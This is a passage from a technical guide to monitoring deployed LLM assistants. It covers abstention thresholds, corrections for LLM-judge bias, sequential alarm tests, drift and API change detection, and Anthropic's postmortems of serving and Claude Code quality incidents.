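If stating the wrong refund period costs the shop €20 in complaints and goodwill, and passing the request to an employee costs €2, the assistant should abstain when the probability of an error exceeds 10%. If a mistake would send money to the wrong account and cost €200, the threshold falls to 1%. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for benchmarks in the form of a confidence target, where a target of 90% corresponds to an error threshold of 10%.

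The rule works only if the probability is calibrated. In the earlier example, the assistant would have answered because its stated confidence of 95% implied a 5% risk of error, but it should have abstained because the true risk was 20%.

Scores such as semantic entropy aren't probabilities at all. For these, an operator can take a labelled sample, rank the answers by score, and compute the total cost at several cut-offs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled answers are wrong, and the costs are again €20 and €2:

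| Answers withheld | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers sent | Error rate of answers sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | €2,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | 7.4% | €1,500 |
| 150 | 60 | 40 | 4.7% | €1,100 |
| 300 | 70 | 30 | 4.3% | €1,200 |
| 500 | 80 | 20 | 4.0% | €1,400 |

Withholding 150 answers costs the least of these options. Only ten of the next 150 answers are wrong, or 6.7%, which is below the 10% at which withholding them would break even. Farquhar and colleagues plot the accuracy of the remaining answers at every cut-off and use the area under the curve to compare methods. An operator can learn more from this area than from AUROC about what customers would experience, although it also depends on the model's original accuracy.

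If scores run higher for Arabic requests than for English ones with the same error rate, a single threshold will leave Arabic-speaking customers with fewer answers for no good reason. Computing the same table for each language would reveal this disparity, provided the sample contains enough errors in each.

### Detectors on unfamiliar inputs

A detector's scores are also least reliable on inputs unlike those used to build it, which is when the operator needs them most. In the 2024 study, the classifier trained on activations did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. Tan and colleagues saw the same with their probes, whose AUROC on repeated errors was between 0.75 and 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, but between 0.69 and 0.79 when they came from different ones.

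An input can be unfamiliar in its length or number of turns as well as its topic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones, and the researchers did not fully solve the problem of conversations with several turns. A shop that trains its probe on single questions could therefore have trouble when a customer pastes in a long email chain or returns to an earlier point after ten messages.

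Semantic entropy has an advantage on unfamiliar inputs because it isn't trained on labelled examples. But it still relies on a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and that grouping may be wrong in a language that was rare in the model's training data. The entropy threshold is also set using earlier requests.

Some methods, such as conformal prediction, come with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction uses a labelled sample to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, such as 5%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that the classical guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the requests carries no information. Deployed assistants break this condition because customers react to earlier replies, documents change and developers update their models. Versions of the method exist for data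 that shift over time, but Xie argues that after a clear change in the system's behaviour, an operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one. For the refund assistant, that would mean labelling fresh answers until they include several dozen errors, which takes about 1,000 answers at an error rate of 5%.

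## Monitoring live traffic

An operator has to grade samples of real conversations and compare the results over time to learn how often the assistant is wrong and whether it is getting worse. Checks on single requests hold back some bad answers, but they don't measure the error rate or how it changes. The operator logs each request with the version of every part of the system, picks conversations at random and from important slices of traffic, and has people or an LLM judge grade them. The operator then estimates the error rate and raises an alarm when it passes a limit.

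There is little official guidance on the details. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and 87 papers. The report lists gaps and obstacles but doesn't prescribe methods. Workshop participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and correct answers to compare outputs with, and that nobody knew what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly. An operator should therefore decide in advance who responds to an alarm and what that person may do. Xie suggests human review, a fallback system or suspending a single feature.

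### What to record

If the refund assistant told a customer "ten days" last Tuesday, engineers can only investigate if they know what the system consisted of at that moment. For each request, the log should contain:

- the time, a session identifier, and slice labels such as language and country
- the exact model version and the provider and endpoint that served it
- the versions of the system prompt and serving code, and the settings, including the temperature
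- the retrieved documents with their versions, and every tool call with its arguments and result
- the model's raw output and the text that the customer saw
- what happened next, such as a rating, a rephrased question or a transfer to an employee

Xie argues that monitoring should analyse the whole history of an interaction, because each request depends on earlier replies. This matters most when the assistant acts in several steps, since a refund to the wrong account may result from an order lookup four steps earlier. Rao and colleagues report that logs are hard to combine when the components run on different servers. Passing the same session identifier to every component lets operators reconstruct the sequence of steps.

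### Choosing conversations to grade

Engineers need a random sample of conversations to estimate the overall error rate. The system should select conversations before anyone knows how they turned out, for instance by drawing a random number when a session starts. The sample should include refusals, crashes and conversations that customers abandoned. Engineers who grade only the conversations that led to complaints will find faults, but they can't tell how common those faults are.

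Sampling replies and sampling sessions give different results. Suppose 90 customers ask one question each and ten customers ask ten each. Those ten account for 10% of the sessions but 53% of the replies. If their conversations are long because the assistant keeps failing, the error rate per reply will be much higher than the share of customers who received a wrong answer. A team can track either figure, as long as it uses the same one throughout. Errors also cluster within sessions, so 1,000 replies from 100 sessions contain less information than 1,000 replies from 1,000 sessions.

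If replies are independent, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an error rate $p$ and $n$ graded replies. At an error rate of 4%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 graded replies and 2.4 with 250. Teams then add conversations from rare or risky slices and reweight the results, as they do with end-to-end tests.

### What each signal can show

People can grade only a small part of the traffic, so operators also use cheaper signals.

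| Signal | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and ratings | Failures that nobody anticipated, in customers' own words | Customers don't report errors they fail to notice |
| Retries, edits and transfers to employees | Friction, without asking anyone | The reason is unclear |
| LLM judge scores | Estimated quality across all traffic | The judge has biases, which can change |
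| Input drift | New topics or groups of customers, without any grading | It doesn't measure the quality of the answers |
| Scheduled test prompts | Changes in the system, because the inputs stay the same | They cover only what somebody wrote down |

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy people to answer them. The raw rate of bad ratings is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 4% are wrong, and 10% of customers with a wrong answer and 1% of those with a right one click "thumbs down". The shop receives 136 bad ratings, 96 of them for right answers. If the error rate doubles to 8%, bad ratings rise only to 172. A more visible button could cause a larger increase with no change in quality.

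Complaints are still worth reading because customers try things that no test covers. According to Tech Trenches, a software engineering newsletter, users twice reported declines in Anthropic's products that the company's own evaluations at first missed.

Every customer's behaviour can be monitored, but it is an ambiguous sign of errors. A customer who rephrases a question may have received a useless answer or may want to know more. An employee who edits a draft reply may be correcting a fact or changing the tone, and a hurried employee may send a wrong draft unedited. An operator can grade 100 of its conversations with rephrased questions and 100 without, then compare how often errors occur in each group.

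### Correcting a biased judge

An LLM judge can grade all the traffic, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its raw scores generally give a biased estimate of quality. People can measure this bias on a random sample and subtract it. Suppose a judge flags 6.0% of all responses as wrong. On 1,000 randomly chosen responses that people have also graded, the judge flags 6.2%, while people find 4.1% wrong. The judge's rate on this sample is 2.1 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all traffic is

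$$6.0 + (4.1 - 6.2) = 3.9\%$$

This method is called prediction-powered inference. The correction removes the bias on average, but whether it makes the estimate more precise than the human grades alone depends on how closely the judge's flags match people's. Suppose that 30 of the judge's 62 flags in the sample are correct, 32 are wrong, and the judge misses 11 responses that people flagged. If the judge has graded so much traffic that its overall rate is practically exact, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. This is no better than the human grades alone, which give 4.1% with a margin of 1.2 points.

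A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight $\eta$:

$$\hat{e} = \eta J_{\text{all}} + (H - \eta J_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $J_{\text{all}}$ and $J_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's rates on all traffic and on the sample, and $H$ is the human rate. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight in this example is about 0.47, which gives an estimate of 4.0% with a margin of 1.0 point. Reaching that precision with human grades alone would take about 1,500 of them.

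*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods with an older one, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of wrong responses that the judge flags, here 30 of 41, or 73.2%. Specificity is the share of right responses that it leaves alone, here 927 of 959, or 96.7%. The estimate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{J_{\text{all}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.060 + 0.967 - 1}{0.732 + 0.967 - 1} \approx 3.8\%$$

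The three estimates differ by far less than their margins of error, which is a good reason to publish the margins too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with LLM judges typically leave out margins of error.

All these corrections depend on labels that represent the traffic being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a correction fitted to one model's outputs may not suit another's, so operators need a steady supply of fresh human grades, even if small.

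### Why daily tests cause false alarms

Suppose the shop grades 100 new replies each day and tests whether the error rate has risen above its usual 4%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. If nothing changes for 30 days, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Testing all the replies collected so far, instead of only the new ones, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten equally spaced tests of the growing data, the risk is about 19%, and it approaches certainty if the testing never stops.

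Sequential tests control the risk over the whole period, however often somebody looks. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The shop starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the error rate is 8%. Each wrong answer multiplies its money by $0.08/0.04 = 2$, and each right answer multiplies it by $0.92/0.96 \approx 0.958$. If the error rate is still 4%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is

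$$0.04 \times 2 + 0.96 \times 0.958 = 1$$

A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20. If the shop raises an alarm at €20, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often it checks. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the money reaches €20 after an average of about 200 graded replies.

A fault that begins later takes longer to detect, because the bets lose money while the assistant works normally. After 1,000 good replies, almost nothing may be left. A classic solution, CUSUM, resets the money to €1 whenever it falls below that amount. The resets give the test unlimited chances to raise a false alarm, so the guarantee is now about the average time between false alarms. With an alarm at €10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 graded replies apart on average, and the test detects a rise to 8% after roughly 570 graded replies.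 At 100 graded replies a day, that is at most one false alarm every 100 days on average and a delay of about six days. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

These figures assume that the shop knows its normal error rate exactly and that errors are independent. Neither is quite true for a live assistant, so an operator should replay old logs through the test to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

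### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the judge correction with a sequential alarm. Before release, their method estimates the normal error rate and computes an upper bound for it. After release, each time step supplies a few answers with true labels and a larger number that only a second model has graded. The method corrects the second model's grades, averages the error rate over all steps since release, and computes a lower bound for this average. It raises an alarm when

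$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is the lower bound at step $t$, $U_0$ the upper bound on the normal rate and $\epsilon$ the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is wide enough to hold at all steps at once, which is why the operator can check it continually.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, the sum of the risks the operator accepts for the two bounds. Zhang and colleagues set these to 0.05 and 0.20 in most of their experiments, so the limit is 25%, which is lenient, although it covers the system's entire life. The guarantee holds even if the second model grades badly, because the true labels correct its mistakes. But it requires the labelled and unlabelled answers at each step to be independent random draws from the same traffic.

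Researchers tested the method on a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from general, medical and common-sense benchmarks. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 onwards, they added harder questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. The average error rate since the start passed the tolerated limit at step 280, and the method raised its alarm at about step 500. A version that used only the labelled answers raised its alarm at about step 530.

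The unlabelled answers shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. The quality of the second model, the grader, mattered more. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest grader. When the researchers gave the weakest grader a fixed weight of 1 instead of adjusting the weight to past data, the alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with labels alone.

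Averaging over the system's whole life also makes the method slow to detect a fault that follows a long good period. Suppose an assistant has a 4% error rate for a year, the operator tolerates an increase of one point, and the rate then jumps to 10%. Even if the operator could measure it perfectly, the average since release would take 73 days to reach 5%. If the rate had jumped after 30 days instead, it would take six. An operator could restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm, so the operator would have to divide the permitted risk among the months.

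### Small faults in large averages

An overall error rate can also hide a serious fault that affects few customers. In a hypothetical case, a fault touches 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 90% to 60%. The overall success rate falls by only

$$0.008 \times 30 = 0.24 \text{ percentage points}$$

from 90% to 89.76%. The number of graded responses needed in each of two periods to detect such a difference is approximately

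$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates before and after. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fault. With 0.9 and 0.8976, the answer is about 250,000 responses per period. Hardly any team could have people grade that many, and an LLM judge's bias could easily shift by 0.24 points between periods.

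If the operator measures the affected requests separately, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and the same formula gives about 30 responses per period. But the operator has to know which slice to look at, and watching many slices brings back the problem of repeated tests. With 200 slices and a 5% risk for each, about ten would raise a false alarm in every period. Dividing the 5% among all 200 solves this but raises the requirement to about 75 responses per slice, or 15,000 in total. An LLM judge can grade that many, and people can then check what it flags.

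*Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Apple's engineers used for products that answered factual questions, such as how tall the US president is. Engineers tagged examples to define subsets, called slices, and the system reported accuracy and other measures for each tag. A slice with 0.1% of queries could matter a great deal if it belonged to a feature shown in an advertisement, and a single product often had hundreds of such slices.

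In Overton, engineers could also mark a tag as a slice, which gave the model extra capacity for those queries. In one product, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 50 points on a slice of rare, ambiguous queries. The operator of a rented language model can't add capacity this way but can still tag queries. Overton measured quality on curated test sets that annotators and engineers kept up to date, so an operator monitoring live traffic also has to tag real requests, with rules or a small classifier.

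Some slices of traffic are too rare to monitor reliably, and some faults affect combinations that nobody thought to tag, such as Arabic questions about orders paid with a gift card. Targeted tests cover part of this gap. When a complaint suggests a pattern, an engineer can write and run 30 or more similar requests instead of waiting for customers to send them.

### Drift tests on embeddings

Drift tests look for changes in the requests without grading the answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that engineers use drift as a substitute for measured quality because they often have no correct answers to compare against once a system is in use.

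Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a method for text. It turns a baseline collection of requests into embeddings and sorts them into a fixed number of clusters with the k-means algorithm. It then assigns each new request to the cluster with the nearest centre and compares the clusters' shares of traffic. If $P$ is the set of old shares, $Q$ the set of new ones and $M$ their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

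$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of requests is 0 if each cluster's share is unchanged and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if the sets have no cluster in common. Suppose a shop's requests used to be 50% about delivery, 30% about refunds and 20% about products, and are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The divergence is about 0.008. The operator has to compare this with the usual variation between weeks to tell whether the change is unusual.

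In tests on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains levelled off between six and ten. The method was generally poor at detecting shifts with Word2Vec, an older type of embedding, but did well with embeddings from OpenAI's language models. Most of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software and had used the method in its product for 18 months. The experiments measured how strongly the score responded to a changed mix of texts, not whether it could detect worse answers.

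The method can also miss new kinds of request, because it assigns every request to the nearest cluster, even when the request is far from all of them. A few questions in Portuguese could spread across the existing clusters and leave their shares unchanged. Tracking both the shares and the average distance from requests to their nearest cluster centre would help reveal such requests.

Drift in the questions doesn't show harm because it doesn't measure the answers. If the shop advertises a kettle and questions about kettles rise from 5% to 20% of traffic, a drift test will show a large change. But if the assistant answers those questions better than others, its overall error rate will fall. Conversely, a changed refund policy makes answers wrong without any drift in the questions. Drift is most useful for deciding what to grade next. When the kettle cluster grows, the operator can grade 50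 conversations from it to check for a problem.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

A customer who rents a model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet, can't inspect the model. Providers typically offer endpoints that they describe as fixed to one version, but they might still retrain the model, store its weights in fewer bits to save money, or change the hardware.

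Scheduled test prompts are the simplest defence. The customer sends the same questions every day with the same settings, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system, not its users. Tech Trenches describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day and runs a control model alongside. A widely read post in October 2026 suggested that Opus 5.5 had become worse. The tracker's completed readings showed no change, but they ended before the post appeared. LiveNerf also fixes the model's effort setting, so it would miss a change to the default most users get. Its author has marked eight answer keys as probably wrong and 30 questions as ambiguous, and repeats the analysis without them. With so few questions, a decline of two or three points on any one day would be hard to distinguish from chance.

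Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew attention to changes in deployed models by comparing versions of ChatGPT on a set of benchmarks. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), uses a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong. The test counts the positions at which two replies differ, and checks whether replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date. It can detect a change that doesn't affect accuracy, but it needs many long replies.

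Newer methods need far fewer tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and request one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the researchers average ten samples from each date. Their test statistic is the mean difference between the averages:

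$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two dates and $k$ is the number of tokens observed. To judge whether $S$ is large, they pool the 20 samples, split them at random into two groups of ten many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

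On five open models that the researchers had altered in controlled ways, this test reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a fixed set of algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with this test, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The researchers then followed 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six providers. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

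In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by looking for inputs on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens are $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their logits. If $T$ is 0.01 and the logits are equal, each token appears half the time. If a small change to the weights makes the logits differ by 0.05, the odds become $e^5$, or 148 to 1, and the less likely token almost disappears from the output.

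The researchers send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different outputs. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later send each prompt three times per check. If a prompt has two equally likely outputs, three replies will be identical a quarter of the time, so one prompt gives little evidence of a change. The method averages the total variation distance between the reference and new replies over all five prompts. In controlled tests it reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost.

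The researchers found at least one tied input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model, as it had announced in its public changelog. Two others may have had a similar cause, and the remaining five are unexplained. The method fails when a provider hides the first tokens that a reasoning model generates, as happened on two endpoints.

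Both tests react to any change, including improvements and harmless changes of hardware, so after an alarm the customer still has to run its evaluation suite to find out whether quality has fallen. The tests also compare an endpoint only with its own past, so they would miss one that had served the wrong model from the beginning. For open models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the endpoint with a copy of the model that the customer runs. It uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise the test and send it to the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models.

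### Privacy limits

The most informative log contains everything that customers wrote, including addresses, bank details and illnesses. Removing names doesn't make it anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details in incident reports could identify the people involved. They also cite a study in which tools for detecting personal data mostly missed sensitive content in sexual conversations. They add that the law may forbid a company to share logs without consent, and that its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

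An operator can limit the exposure by removing account numbers before storage, restricting who may read full conversations, and deleting the text after a set period while keeping grades and version numbers for longer. But if the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't apply an improved judge to last year's traffic, so its long-term comparisons depend on the old judge's grades.

Aggregate analysis reduces the number of conversations staff have to read. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only the groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio is a well-known example. Its developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and acknowledge that the tool can't establish with certainty what users intended.

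A minimum group size also makes small faults harder to find. Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a week and its reports hide groups of fewer than 200. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would appear in about 80 conversations a week, so weekly reports would never show it. A four-week report would include about 320 and show the group, but up to three weeks later.

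## Tracing a failure to its cause

Monitoring can reveal that an assistant's answers have become worse, but the operator still has to find out which part of the system to repair. Engineers can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on the exact build that customers use, with the same settings, documents and conversation history. Replies vary, so send the request at least 20 times and record how often it fails.
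2. Find the slice where failures are concentrated. Compare failure rates by language, model version, server, length of conversation and every other field in the log.
3. Line up the start of the failures with every change to the system, including changes that nobody expected to affect the answers.
4. Vary one part at a time and keep everything else the same.
5. Reverse the suspected cause and check that the failures stop. In a test environment, put it back and check that they return.

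Suppose a shop's assistant gave the wrong refund period in 300 of last week's 10,000 replies. One of the shop's four servers produced 240 of those errors, although it handled only 2,500 replies. Its error rate was 9.6%, compared with 0.8% for the other three combined. That gap is far too large to be chance. But an engineer who compares hundreds of subsets of the replies will also find smaller gaps that are due to chance, so it helps to check the pattern on another week's conversations.

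According to the change log, this server received new code for assembling prompts on Monday, the day the errors began. The engineer runs the same 100 requests through the old and new code, with the same model, documents and settings. If only the new code produces the errors, and restoring the old code on the live server stops them, the engineer can be fairly confident that the new code caused them.

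Removing one component to measure its effect is called an ablation. Ablations can mislead when changes interact. Suppose the shop changed both its prompt and its temperature, with these error rates:

| | Old temperature | New temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 4% | 4% |
| New prompt | 4% | 12% |

When two changes cause errors only in combination, an engineer who adds each one separately to the old version will find no problem, but removing either from the faulty version brings the error rate back to 4%. If each change causes the errors on its own, removing just one from the faulty version won't help. Testing in both directions is therefore safer. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so engineers first need to shorten the list using the slice and the start date.

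Four incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show where this procedure becomes difficult. The main account of each comes from the company responsible, which held the logs and decided what to publish.

### Overlapping server faults at Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse replies from Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

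| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The router starts sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration starts to corrupt some output |
| 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler fault |
| 29 August | A routine change to load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
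| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and withdraws the new token code from Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the token code from Opus 3 |
| 18 September | The routing fix has reached all platforms |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably get the same server for follow-up questions. Some users therefore got repeated bad replies while others noticed nothing.

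About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of a bad reply, someone who sent 40 would have a 33% chance of getting at least one. The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms, so dividing the data by platform was useful. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

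The corrupted output was easier to recognise. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier status notice in which Anthropic reported that the problem in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and ended on 28 August. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September. Once engineers find the cause of a failure in one model, they should check every other model that runs on the same software.

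### The top-k fault, step by step

The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose because an earlier workaround had hidden it. To choose a token, Claude's serving software ranks the candidates by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by probability. Finding the most probable candidates is called a top-k operation. When the model runs on Google's AI chips (TPUs), it is spread across many of them, so the chips have to exchange data to rank the tokens.

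The fault developed as follows:

1. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32-bit numbers to make them faster.
2. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree. To take a simplified example, "five" with a probability of 0.4012 is ahead of "ten" with 0.4008, but they tie if a computer keeps only two digits. These disagreements sometimes made the software discard the most probable token.
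3. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that this happened occasionally at temperature zero and added a workaround.
4. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to the mixed precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate top-k operation, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

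Suppose "five" has a probability of 0.90, "ten" has 0.06 and all other tokens share 0.04. If the software drops "five", the probability of "ten" rises to $0.06/0.10$, or 60%. The customer would probably receive the wrong refund period even though the model's weights had made the right one far more likely.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated the operation from the rest of the system by reproducing the fault in a small piece of code, which gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors.

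Anthropic observed the fault directly in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were compatible with the fault. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. The diagnosis is much firmer for Haiku 3.5 than for the other two models. The company then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and to 32-bit numbers for some related steps.

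Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had given new versions to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent can introduce a syntax error, repair it and still pass the test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, because it looked routine.

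Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system. Testing the live system matters for routing faults, because a test sent directly to the right server will pass even if the router is faulty.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

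A second set of complaints concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces them to three changes in the product around the model. The model's weights hadn't changed, and API customers were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Weaker results, especially on hard tasks |
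| Removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Lower coding quality |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Claude Code sometimes reasoned so long that it seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually restored high effort. The cause was a poor product decision rather than a software bug. An average over many tasks would have understated the harm to people whose tasks were unusually difficult.

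The caching bug came from an attempt to save computation. Claude Code stores the text the model has already processed so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every step, but it discards this stored copy after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the model had to process everything again, so Anthropic decided to shorten the text by removing old reasoning once.

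Instead, the software removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while a tool was running, it removed even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. After each removal, the stored copy also no longer matched the conversation, so the model had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

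The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested an external build. Testing the public build is therefore necessary but not always enough. To see this bug, a tester also needed a session that had been idle for an hour and the same display settings as affected users. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

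The brevity instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately removed the instruction.

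That was a sensible precaution, but the figure is weak evidence of how much quality users lost. It comes from one of several evaluations, Anthropic gives no margin of error, and checking many lines against many tests will produce some drops by chance. The same result on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also attributes the harm to this instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect might differ in another prompt.

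In response, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It also tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### What users could find out from outside

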